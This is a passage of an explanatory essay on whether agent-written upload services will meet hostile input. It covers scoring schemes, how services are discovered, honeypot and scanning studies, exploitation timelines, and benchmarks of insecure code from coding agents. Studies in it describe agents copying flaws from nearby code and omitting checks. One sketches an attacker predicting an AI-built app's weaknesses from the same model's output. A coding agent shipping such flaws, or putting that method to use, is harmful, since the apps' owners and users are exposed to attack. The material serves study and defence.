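The office tool is initially rated "network" because its own upload page receives the archive. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) lets an analyst change this to "adjacent" if they are highly confident that the system is on a secure network that the internet can't reach. The change may lower the score only slightly, as in FIRST's example of a flaw in the MySQL database, where the score falls from 5.1 to 4.9.

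CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* includes an example that closely resembles the login page on the internet. Two employees manage a website through a password-protected portal that they can open from anywhere in the world. The example rates the exposure as controlled because the portal has few authorised users. That makes sense for a flaw that only a logged-in user can reach, such as the importer's. Anyone could reach a flaw in the login form itself, so one server can deserve two ratings.

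#### Input that arrives through another system

A flaw can be rated "local" even if the person who made the malicious archive is on another continent. FIRST tells analysts to use this rating when one system receives the malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate system that has the flaw. Its example is a browser that downloads a malicious document, saves it and starts the program that opens it.

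Suppose the laptop's owner asks the agent to make the importer unpack every archive that her mail program saves to a certain folder. Anyone who knows her email address can now send it input, but the attack vector is still local because the mail program receives the messages. If the importer collected the mail itself, the same flaw would have a network attack vector, even though a stranger could overwrite the same file by sending the same archive to the same address. The attack vector alone would therefore mislead her about who can reach her importer. CVSS separately rates whether a user has to take part in the attack, so the mail-folder version would score higher than a script she starts by hand.

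Specialists disagree about such cases. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its own ratings with those of the organisations that register flaws. For CVE-2024-45335, the registering organisation chose "adjacent", but NVD's analyst chose "local" because the vulnerable component parses the file locally. NVD gave the same reason for changing "network" to "local" for CVE-2023-49600.

FIRST does take the route into account for libraries, which are code that many programs share. An analyst scoring a flaw in an image-conversion library should assume a reasonable worst case, in which some program passes the library unchecked images from the internet, and so rate the flaw as network. The flaw then needs a new rating for each program that uses the library. The rating becomes local if the program works only on local files, and the score falls to 0 if the program never calls the faulty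 function. Code that an agent wrote to unpack files on a laptop needs the same reassessment when somebody copies it into a public service.

SSVC handles indirect input better. SEI's *System Exposure* tells owners to judge a system where it is deployed. Its example is a device on a car's internal network, whose exposure depends on whether a unit with a mobile connection shares that network. Under CERT/CC's guidance, exposure is normally controlled rather than small if other machines on the network can browse the web or receive email, so few laptops would be rated small. A PC that uses the web or email without the usual protections, such as an updated firewall, counts as open.

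SSVC has only three exposure values, however, so an office tool that accepts archives only from colleagues' scanners gets the same rating as one that accepts them from hundreds of customers. The login restricts who can upload a file, but the danger comes from whoever made it, so private tools need separate treatment. Neither scheme accounts for how long the importer will stay reachable, and only SSVC covers whether strangers can find it. CERT/CC treats a component as open if it is visible on Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet.

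### How strangers find an address

A web address such as `importer.example.com/upload` consists of a host name and a path. The host name maps to a numerical IP address, where the program listens on one of about 65,000 numbered ports. Strangers can find a page through any of these parts, even if its owner has told no one about it.

Host names become public quickly. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates generally record them in public logs that anyone can search. Unless the certificate covers a whole domain without naming individual hosts, the log shows the new host name, often before the owner has shared it. The domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into IP addresses, doesn't normally provide a full list of a domain's names, but anyone can use it to check likely ones, such as `test` or `upload`. Search engines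 and web archives find pages by following links. Crissy Field used one such archive to find the Lovable apps it scanned.

#### Unusual ports

Searchers can also do without names and contact every IP address in turn. Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2022), in *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports*, calculate that trying every port at all 3.7 billion addresses of the older and still common type, IPv4, would take 5.6 years at one gigabit per second. Dividing by the number of ports gives about 45 minutes to try one port at every address. Anyone with a connection that fast could therefore reach an importer on port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web pages, in under an hour.

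Moving the software to an unusual port puts it among many other services. Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2021) found in *LZR* that only 3 percent of services using the web's basic protocol, HTTP, were on port 80, and only 6 percent of those using the encryption protocol TLS were on the usual port, 443. Services on unexpected ports were more likely to be insecure. The researchers traced this to household and industrial devices that offer insecure services on non-standard ports, so the unusual port is not itself the cause.

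Using an unusual port does make a service somewhat harder to find. The 2022 paper estimates that a search engine covering the five thousand most populated ports still misses 63 percent of services, so an owner who doesn't find her importer on such a search engine can't conclude that it is hidden. The paper also shows how to search the remaining ports with less traffic. Machines with one particular port open tend to have certain others open too, and machines from the same manufacturer or on the same network resemble each other. The researchers' system learned these patterns from a small random sample, then found 92.5 percent of services on ports where at least two addresses responded, using 131 times less traffic than trying everything. At the same speed, a scan that would have taken 5.6 years would take about two weeks.

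The length of exposure matters here. The researchers scanned the same sample of addresses twice in June 2021, ten days apart, and 9 percent of the services had disappeared by the second scan. A demonstration that runs for an afternoon on an odd port might be gone before a two-week search reaches it. On port 80, though, an afternoon is long enough for several complete scans. Someone who already has the machine's IP address has only 65,000 ports to try, whichever one the importer uses.

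#### Unusual paths

To measure how soon strangers find a new service, the security company Wallarm set up decoy APIs (interfaces that programs send requests to) in 14 locations around the world. The decoys had IP addresses but no host names. ITPro's *Security researchers set up an API honeypot to dupe hackers* reports that in the first 20 days, the average decoy was discovered within 29 seconds and the slowest within 34. Wallarm warned that common paths such as `/status` and `/health` would be found in well under two minutes.

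Wallarm sells API protection, and its decoys were unusually easy to find because they recorded requests on every port. An importer listening on one port would probably wait longer for its first request. The experiment is better evidence that leaving a service unannounced and without a host name gives it almost no protection than it is of how quickly a typical service would be found. Wallarm recommended that services that have to accept requests without a login use less common paths, or preferably long random ones.

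#### Is an unguessable link private?

A long random path stops people from guessing a link. A random UUID, a standard type of identifier, has 2^122 possible values, or about 5 × 10^36. Someone trying a million a second would need nearly 10^23 years on average to find a particular link.

A code that merely looks random may be much easier to guess. Six lowercase letters allow about 309 million combinations. If a service has issued 10,000 links with such codes, someone looking for any valid link needs about 31,000 guesses on average, which takes about half a minute at a thousand guesses a second. As with the scans for missing database rules, the searcher is almost certain to find somebody's link, even though each owner may be an unlikely target.

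Even a UUID protects only the address that contains it. Suppose the agent puts the importer's page at a random path, but the page sends its archives to `/upload`, which accepts them from anyone. A searcher who tries that common path can send archives there without finding the page.

The link can also leak without being guessed. Its recipients may forward it or paste it into a public document, where a crawler can pick it up, and it stays in browser histories, chat archives and server logs. Wallarm's decoys and the port scans didn't measure how often this happens. The importer can't tell a stranger with the link from the colleague it was meant for, because the link is all it requires. Grok Build's default audience, "Anyone with the link", describes this arrangement. An unguessable link therefore makes the importer hard to find but doesn't limit who may use it. If the owner also requires a login,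 and the upload function enforces it, a stranger with a leaked link can't get past the login form.

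## Whether hostile input will arrive at a public service

A public upload page lets strangers search the importer for flaws, but perhaps none of them will bother. The thesis says that its owner should expect hostile input all the same. The argument for judging the importer by such input has four premises:

1. Public addresses receive hostile traffic continually.
2. Over an artifact's life, that traffic will include input that triggers its flaw.
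3. Whatever people can expect to happen over a product's life is an ordinary condition of its use.
4. Work should survive the ordinary conditions of its use.

If all four claims are true, the importer that lets an archive overwrite `start.py` becomes defective when its owner makes it public. Measurements can nearly settle the claim about traffic and provide some evidence about whether that traffic will trigger a flaw, but they can't settle what counts as ordinary or what work should survive.

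### Traffic at addresses that offer nothing

Researchers record unprompted traffic with *network telescopes*, which are sets of internet addresses where nobody offers a service or expects a message. In April 2025, Kempen, Mok and colleagues ran one on 336 virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that each behave like a separate one) rented from five cloud companies (*A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, 2026). The machines recorded whatever arrived and never answered.

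Together the machines logged about 5.7 million packets a day, or roughly 17,000 per address. The researchers also counted about 46 distinct sources per address per hour. A single machine probably received packets from more sources than that, because the figure appears to count each source only once, even if it contacted several machines. An owner who rents a machine for the importer gets the same kind of address.

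These counts overstate the danger. Cloud companies reuse addresses, so some packets were meant for an address's previous user. Others came from organisations that scan the internet openly. Over the whole period, Kempen and colleagues identified about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanners such as Shodan.

A small share of sources sends most of the scanning traffic. Anand, Dainotti and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners*, studied traffic sent to about 500,000 unused addresses and called a source aggressive if it contacted at least a tenth of them. In 2022, 155,010 sources met this definition. They made up less than 0.3 percent of the sources that reached these addresses but sent 65 percent of the packets.

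Most of these aggressive sources disclosed nothing about their purpose. However, the paper's packet counts for three routers at a US academic network on one day in October 2022 imply that organisations that disclose their scanning sent about 60 percent of the aggressive scanners' packets. Whoever sends it, a packet that only checks whether a port is open is not hostile input, since the owner of a public service permits people to connect to it.

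### What visitors do when a machine answers

Researchers use *honeypots*, decoys that answer like real systems and record what visitors try to do to them. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a honeypot at the University of Dhaka that imitated SSH and Telnet, two services for controlling a computer remotely. In 12 days it logged 63,247 hits from 4,262 addresses, the first within an hour. Only 14 of the hits led to attempts to download malicious software, though the article calls all of them attacks.

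A home connection attracts similar attention. For *22 Seconds to Compromise*, Jiminez (2026) ran an SSH honeypot on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and recorded more than 112,000 sessions in 30 days. One visitor logged in with a weak password and within 22 seconds had installed a key for later access and changed the administrator's password. The visitor was clearly a script, and it repeated the same commands every few minutes. Other people had recorded the same source trying passwords all over the internet, so it had not singled out this computer.

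Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (2025, *Decoy Databases*) ran 278 database honeypots for 20 days in March and April 2024. On 58 of them, visitors could do more than try to log in. Of the 3,665 addresses that contacted those 58, the researchers classed 324, about 9 percent, as exploiting them rather than just looking. Some manipulated the database, some copied and deleted the data to demand a ransom, and others used the database to take over the machine it ran on.

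*Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds* describes an experiment in which Unit 42 put 320 honeypots (decoy services) online in the summer of 2021 with deliberately weak passwords such as "admin". Attackers broke into 80 percent of them within a day and all of them within a week. On average, they took about three hours to break into an SSH honeypot and about 41 hours to break into a file-sharing one. Unit 42 found that services lasted longer when fewer attackers were interested in them.

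The evidence for continual hostile traffic is therefore strong, but it mostly concerns services that attackers already know how to abuse. The importer has an upload page, and none of the honeypots described here measured how often strangers send crafted archives to such a page.

Web honeypots are a closer comparison. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase* describes decoy websites that in 2025 sometimes recorded more than 20 gigabytes of requests in a day. Among the busiest sources, the most requested address was the home page, with 38 billion requests. The second was `/__api__/v1/config/domains`, with 33 billion, a path that the centre links to scanning for SonicWall security products. Other sources requested `/.env`, a file in which developers often keep passwords. An importer without these paths would return an error and suffer no harm.

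Some public apps also receive less traffic than their IP address does. A hosting platform may put many apps at one address and use the host name in each request to choose between them. A scanner that has only the IP address never reaches the importer, although it may find the host name in a certificate log. The claim about continual hostile traffic still holds, but much of that traffic is aimed at other people's software.

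### A formula for arrival

Whether an attack on the importer's own flaw arrives depends on three quantities. Let λ be the number of hostile requests that reach the importer each day, *q* the share of them that would trigger the flaw, and *t* the number of days it stays public. The expected number of triggering requests is then λ*qt*. If these requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the probability that none arrives is exp(−λ*qt*), so the probability of at least one is

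*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*qt*).

For small *q*, this gives nearly the same result as the earlier formula for a rare archive among *N* ordinary uploads, with λ*t* in place of *N*.

Suppose that 100 hostile requests a day reach the importer and that one in 10,000 would trigger its flaw. The owner should expect one triggering request every 100 days on average. The probability of at least one is 26 percent in the first 30 days and 97 percent in a year. These inputs are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured λ or *q* for an upload page like this one. The result depends heavily on *q*:

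| Share of hostile requests that trigger the flaw | Chance within 30 days | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

The length of exposure matters as much as the amount of traffic. If *q* is one in 10,000, a demonstration online for four hours has about one chance in 600 of receiving a triggering request. If the owner forgets to take it down, it will almost certainly receive one within a year.

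#### Attacks come in waves

The formula wrongly assumes that one attack doesn't make another more likely. On the day Jiminez studied most closely, 21 sources logged in to the honeypot, most of them within the same hour and a half. At one of the five cloud companies, Kempen and colleagues saw a single network alternate between silence and bursts of traffic. On the days it was active, it accounted for 41 to 74 percent of all packets.

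If triggering requests come in waves, a service that receives the same average number of them is less likely to receive any in a given year. In the example, the importer receives an average of 3.65 triggering requests a year. If they come in waves of 50, it receives an average of 0.073 waves a year, and the probability of at least one request in a year falls from 97 percent to 7 percent. But when a wave does come, the importer receives 50 attacks, probably before its owner has noticed the first.

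#### Nobody knows *q*

Averaging *q* over different kinds of flaw can also mislead. Suppose attackers never try half of all flaws, and *q* is two in 10,000 for the other half. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance that a randomly chosen flaw is triggered within a year is about 50 percent instead of 97, because attackers trigger nearly all the flaws they try and none of the rest. For any particular importer, it therefore matters most whether anybody is looking for its kind of flaw.

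#### Disclosure changes *q*

A flaw can also change suddenly from one kind to the other. If *q* has one value for *t*₁ days and another for the next *t*₂ days, the exponent becomes −λ(*q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂). Suppose one hostile request in ten million triggers the importer's flaw by chance. After 300 days, the probability of a hit is 0.3 percent. Then somebody publishes a working attack, and one hostile request in a hundred carries it. Two days later, the probability is about 87 percent.

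Something similar happened to PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. Financial Express' *PHP flaw exposes shrinking window to patch software* reports that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, and that the problem had existed for nearly 14 years. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and an exploit (a ready-made attack on a flaw) appeared online. A site owner who had used PHP safely for a decade could infer very little from that about the risk of attack the following week.

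### The flaw that nobody looks for

The main objection to the second premise is that scanners try known attacks on known products, because the same attack then works in many places. A flaw in one user's importer is in no catalogue and has no published exploit. On this view, if the app is obscure, *q* may be zero, and no amount of traffic will make up for that.

Much of the evidence supports this. The billions of requests for a SonicWall path could have harmed only SonicWall products. In an earlier study listed by Song and colleagues, Dodson and colleagues ran 120 decoys of industrial control equipment for 13 months. They recorded only nine attacks on the specialised industrial services, compared with 3,919 malicious interactions on one other port.

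Attackers appear to leave most flaws alone, even publicly catalogued ones. Google's threat researchers found evidence of exploitation for one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, from the security company VulnCheck, gives a higher figure of 1.4 percent, but it divides all flaws first seen exploited in the first half of the year, including old ones, by the number newly published.

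These ratios don't apply directly to the importer. They describe catalogued flaws, mostly in products that have many users and whose makers often publish a fix. An app that an agent built for one person usually has no catalogue entry, so an attack on it wouldn't appear in the data, and there may be nobody to install a fix. The ratios do show that a flaw's existence isn't enough for attackers to exploit it.

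### Flaws that agents repeat

The objection is much weaker for repeated flaws, because one search can cover many obscure apps, as Crissy Field's scan did. The importer's flaw is also a repeated one, and people were writing it into their code long before coding agents were common.

Early studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of security-relevant code completions were vulnerable. That rate doesn't show whether agents make flaws more uniform. If every flaw were different, an attacker would still have to search for each one separately, but three lines of evidence suggest that the flaws are often similar.

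#### The same omissions in separate apps

Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that the security company Theori had five models build 28 apps and then attacked the apps. The first scans produced 8,827 detections, which Theori reduced to 434 findings by removing duplicates and testing the rest with working attacks. The largest group, 21 percent, let an attacker exhaust an app's resources, for instance because the app didn't limit the rate of requests. Nearly every project had such flaws. In the importer, an agent might not limit the size of an unpacked archive.

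Nearly half of the critical findings involved exposed secrets, including default keys from quick-start templates. When a user logs in, many apps give the user's browser a token signed with a secret key, then accept any request that carries a correctly signed token. If the agent leaves the template's key in place, anyone who has seen the template can sign their own token and may be able to pose as another user. An attacker can try the same key on every app that seems to come from that template. Functional checks miss the flaw because login still works.

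Theori rarely found textbook injection flaws, so agents don't repeat every classic mistake. Its sample of 28 apps is also small.

#### Predicting flaws from the outside

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether an attacker could predict an app's hidden weaknesses from its visible features. The method works as follows:

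1. The attacker has the same AI model that built the target generate many other apps.
2. She runs two code-analysis tools on those apps and records which warnings tend to accompany which features, such as a login or a file upload.
3. She visits the target, lists the features she can see, and looks up the warnings that usually go with them.

The researchers used 1,050 programs from six models. When they left one category of app out of the table and then tested the table on that category, its predictions were right for up to 85.67 percent of apps on average. This standard is generous, since a prediction counted as right if even one of its warnings matched the tools' warnings about the target. The predictions averaged about five warning types from one tool and eight from the other, and a warning is not a working attack. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are no longer the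 newest. Still, an attacker with a short list of likely weaknesses has much less searching to do than one without. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the entry for document uploads listed a way to run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser and error messages that reveal internal details.

#### Copying within one code base

Agents can also copy flaws from existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code nearby. In one experiment with 96 tasks, agents built a new web application in a folder that already held others. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of results that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percent on average, compared with building the application alone.

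The effect was far larger in the other experiment, which used 20 pairs of tasks from real projects in C and C++, where memory errors are common. The researchers removed a piece of code and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project kept a safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. The share of secure results was 35.4 percent lower on average with the insecure examples. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the copying.

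If a company's agent copies the importer's unpacking loop into a photo uploader and a payroll tool, an attacker who finds the flaw in one can look for it in the others. However, the experiments concern copying within a project, so they don't show that unrelated apps share flaws this way.

#### Finding the apps

An attacker who knows a common flaw may be able to find apps to try it on through an ordinary search engine. The security company Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with tools such as Lovable and Replit, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Google and similar engines listed many of these apps, and some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

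### What a search costs now

Suppose that breaking into one small app is worth $2 to a criminal and that finding a flaw takes $1,000 of skilled work. Ignoring the cost of the attacks, the search pays only if more than 500 apps share the flaw. If AI cuts the cost of the search to $20, eleven apps are enough. A flaw that exists in only one app is then worth looking for only if breaking into that app is worth more than $20. These invented amounts show why cheaper searching first endangers apps that share a flaw, and last endangers apps that have unique flaws and are worth little to a criminal.

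Searching for software vulnerabilities has become easier for people with little skill. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a popular system for running websites, and more than 40,000 sites used the add-on. This is a single success, and people who tried and found nothing are less likely to write about it.

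AI can also look for one-off flaws. Kevin Stubbings, a researcher at the software platform GitHub, built an automated procedure in which a model examines the code of Android apps. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (2026) describes some of the results. Wikipedia's app, for example, checked only the end of a linked site's name, so it trusted `evil-wikipedia.org`. Finding this mistake required studying that particular app, but Stubbings can run the same procedure on any app whose code he has, which makes the difference between one-off and repeated flaws smaller for someone searching for them.

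The results still needed an expert, because the model kept reporting trivial problems and misjudged how serious some flaws were. Attackers may tolerate such mistakes better than researchers can, since attackers can just try each suspected flaw. But they usually can't read the code on a private app's server, so the importer is harder to study than a program with public code.

Attackers have also automated the work of exploiting flaws after disclosure. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* recounts an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. Four days after an advisory about PaperCut, a program for managing printers, an attacker began building exploits with the help of AI and broke into a real victim less than four hours later. GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained full control of the wider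 network at only 12 organisations. In November 2026 Google described a separate system, exploit_agent, whose operators had set it up to compare software before and after a fix, look for the flaw and attack it without human approval of each step. Google did not show that all of the system's exploits worked.

So far, the rise in flaws discovered with AI tools has not led to an equal rise in attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 such flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* includes the view that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. That is better news for actively maintained products than for a forgotten upload page, whose owner benefits from defenders' discoveries only if somebody applies them to her code.

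#### From disclosure to attack

Several companies measure how soon attacks follow once a flaw is public:

- In production servers' reports to the security company CrowdSec, attackers reached 36 percent of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and another 27 percent within a week, according to CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026).
- For the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports.
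- VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The medians differ so much partly because the companies study different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months, however old the flaws were. Of these, 23 percent had been exploited on or before the day of publication, but about 30 percent had been public for more than a year, so a flaw that isn't exploited in its first month may still be exploited much later.

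All these figures leave out flaws that nobody was seen to exploit, and careless wording can hide this. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers exploited within 48 hours 91 percent of vulnerabilities that had public attack code. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) is more exact, applying the 91 percent only to *observed exploited* vulnerabilities with such code. The finding therefore shows how quickly attackers move when they do attack, which is not evidence that they use nearly every published exploit.

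No one will announce a flaw in a particular user's importer, but disclosures about other software can still help attackers target it. Somebody may find a flaw in a library the importer depends on. Researchers may also report that a popular agent tends to omit a certain check, and attackers then learn what to try on every app the agent has built. The agent's maker can improve the next version, but the apps already online stay as they are until their owners update them.

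#### What remains of the objection

A one-off flaw in an obscure app may well never be attacked, especially if the code is private and the app holds nothing worth stealing. The second premise is false for such a flaw, but much more plausible for a repeated flaw, like the importer's, in an app that stays online for years. The attacker still has to guess where the program keeps its code before she can overwrite `start.py`, though agents may make this easier by arranging their projects alike.

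The owner can't easily tell which kind of flaw she has, since she doesn't know of either. But she can ask whether her importer survives the attacks that people already try on upload pages. If it does, only less familiar flaws remain, and the objection is strongest for those.

### Why most inputs never arrive

It is not literally true that any input will eventually arrive on the internet, though people sometimes shorten the argument to that claim, and RFC 1122's warning about unlikely packets comes close to it. A 100-byte file can take 256^100 forms, or about 10^241. A service that received a trillion different files every second for a trillion years would receive about 3 × 10^31 of them, practically none of the total.

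The hostile input that arrives is a tiny and heavily selected part of what is possible. Attackers send inputs that worked somewhere else, that a tool can produce easily, or that would gain them a lot if they succeeded. Examples include the requests for `/.env`, an archive with two dots in a file name, and one visitor's attempt to log in to Jiminez's honeypot as "minecraft" with the password "12345". An archive of exactly 7,919 files does not fit this description, even if that number triggers a flaw, unless somebody reads the code and sees a way to profit from the flaw.

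Because of this selection, the agent can start with the methods attackers already use and the effects that would reward them, such as running their own code or reading other people's documents. It doesn't have to prepare for every possible file.

### Whether frequent conditions are ordinary ones

The third premise moves from what will probably happen to what counts as ordinary use of a product. The word "expect" makes this step look easier than it is, because it can mean either predicting something or considering it normal. A shopkeeper may predict thefts without considering theft a normal way to use the shop.

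How often a hazard occurs doesn't by itself determine whether a product should protect against it. Pickpockets are common in crowded stations, but few people would call a coat badly made because a thief could reach into its pocket. Most buildings never have a serious fire, yet people still expect them to have a way out. Cars are perhaps the closest comparison to a public service. Nobody buys a car to crash it, but crashes are a predictable result of driving, and a car without seat belts would be a bad car even if its owner never had an accident.

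Someone wearing a coat with an open pocket can see that the pocket offers no protection and keep her wallet elsewhere, but a passenger in a car can do little for herself once a crash begins. The importer's owner is more like the passenger, since she can't see that the code joins names to paths without checking them, and everything looks normal until the program restarts.

Hostile archives are also closely tied to what she asked for. A public upload page exists to accept files from strangers, and crafted archives arrive by the same route as harmless ones. An attacker who bribes an employee of the hosting company might do equal damage, but that danger doesn't come from accepting archives, and no importer could do much about it. The premise should therefore define a condition as ordinary if it predictably accompanies the use that the owner asked for. The condition's frequency is then evidence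 that it accompanies that use.

Others may still have a duty to guard against an attack, even though it is a crime and the attacker is certainly to blame. A bank can't excuse having no lock on its vault by pointing out that robbery is illegal.

How common an attack seems depends on how broadly the judge describes it. Hostile requests are almost certain to reach a public service. Archives designed to write files outside the folder they are extracted into are less common, and an archive that defeats Python's recommended protection through an undiscovered fault is rarer still. All three descriptions may apply to the same file, so the judge could call any successful attack expected by choosing the broadest description, or unexpected by choosing the narrowest.

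The fairest description is probably one that a competent developer could have used beforehand. Developers have known for years that archives may contain file names that lead outside the extraction folder, so an agent could have planned for that kind of input without foreseeing any particular file. Nobody could have planned that way for the fault in Python before it was discovered. Traffic measurements show which kinds of attack are common, but not how broadly to define a kind.

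### Whether work should survive ordinary conditions

The fourth premise needs an exception. Work should survive ordinary conditions unless somebody else has agreed to deal with them. Rain is an ordinary condition for an outdoor camera, so a camera that fails in the first shower is badly made. But if the buyer has agreed to mount it under a roof, the maker may reasonably leave out the waterproof case.

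Software can also have outside protection of this kind. In the PaperCut campaign, a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a program, stopped at least one attempt. The importer's owner could use such a firewall or run each upload in a temporary environment with nothing worth stealing. An agent can reasonably leave out a protection because the owner has another in place, provided that it covers the same attack. If the agent only assumes that the other protection exists and is wrong, the crafted archive still overwrites `start.py`.

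## What coding agents build when security is not mentioned

A user who asks only for a document importer leaves the agent to decide which attacks the importer should withstand. Researchers can study these decisions by giving agents ordinary requests and then attacking the resulting software.

### Requests that leave security out

Wu and colleagues published the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench) in October 2026. They started from 150 known flaws. They took 115 from public catalogues, and security experts modelled the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each flaw, the researchers removed the faulty code three times, first as a single function, then as a whole file, and then as a larger part of the project, typically a few thousand lines. Each time, they described what the missing code should do. This produced 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

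The descriptions give no advice about security. Reviewers checked that each statement held for both the faulty and the repaired version of the program, so that no description required the flaw or gave away the repair. The agent can build and run its program, but two hidden sets of tests decide the result. Functional tests check the behaviour in the description, while security tests attack the running program and look for an effect, such as a file in a forbidden place. As a control, the researchers pasted the repair into the faulty code as comments, which do not run, and kept a task only if this version still failed the security tests.

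Six models, running as coding agents, tried each task once:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

A model's skill at producing working code was a poor predictor of how secure that code was. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks but secured the fewest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than the others, but its working programs were secure about as often as those of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. One success was also not good evidence that a model could handle a flaw reliably. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 flaws.

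These rates don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written programs are insecure. Every task comes from a place where the original code had a known flaw, and most code doesn't present the same risk. When choosing from the public catalogues, the researchers also preferred large projects and repairs that touched many lines. Some agents may also have remembered the original code. Experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the public project's code along with its flaw. However, the security tests check only for the known flaw, so a program that passes them may still be open to other attacks.

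Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to count such additional flaws in *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a set of 105 tasks in C and C++. Each task restores a project to the point just before a programmer introduced a memory flaw, and gives the agent the requirement the programmer was working on. The best combination, the SWE-agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code for 46.7 percent of tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8 percent. The researchers also ran a scanner over the new code, but when they checked 120 flagged samples, about half were false alarms and 11.4 percent were definitely vulnerable. The models date from 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

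A human programmer had introduced the flaw in each of these 105 tasks, so an agent that avoided it did better in that respect than that programmer. LSCBench also starts from code that was already faulty, so neither benchmark can show that agents write less secure code than people do.

### Which attacks agents guard against

The overall rate conceals large differences between types of weakness. LSCBench divides its flaws into eight groups, and the last column gives the results for all six models together:

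| Weakness | What goes wrong | Flaws | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses memory outside the space set aside for its data | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | An outsider controls where the program reads or writes files, or what kind it accepts | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | The program runs part of its input as a command or code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | The program creates whatever objects its input names | 7 | 19.0% |
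| Access control | The program lets users do things they have no right to do | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values it should refuse | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider gets the server to fetch something it should not | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold | 8 | 0.7% |

The document importer's flaw, known as path traversal, is in the second group. In the 18 scenarios of this kind, 88.0 percent of attempts worked and 23.1 percent were also secure. The bottom two percentages come from very few successes, three in 126 attempts for request forgery and one in 144 for information exposure. Each of these two groups has only seven or eight flaws, so the exact figures could easily change, but all six models did badly on both.

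An example from each end of the table helps explain the difference. One memory task came from libheif, a library for a photo format. The missing code had to follow a list of references that might be empty. Five of the six models wrote code that handled an empty list safely. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as a careful programmer would even if nobody ever attacked the program. The record of its work contains no discussion of a malicious photo.

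Another task came from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a server. A user can give it an address to fetch a model from, and an address beginning with `file://` refers to a file on the server itself. The official repair checks that the file is inside the models folder. All six models left out this check, so a user could make the server return files from elsewhere on its disk. The local files GPT-5.6 Sol used to test its version were all inside the permitted folder. The document importer was missing almost the same check, but for writing files rather than reading them.

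The information exposure example comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of its settings is a password that the program must read but never print. All six models gave the password the same labels as neighbouring settings, and those labels allowed the program to print it. The password then appeared in reports that the tool's users publish. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that this group of settings appeared in the output and treated the result as correct.

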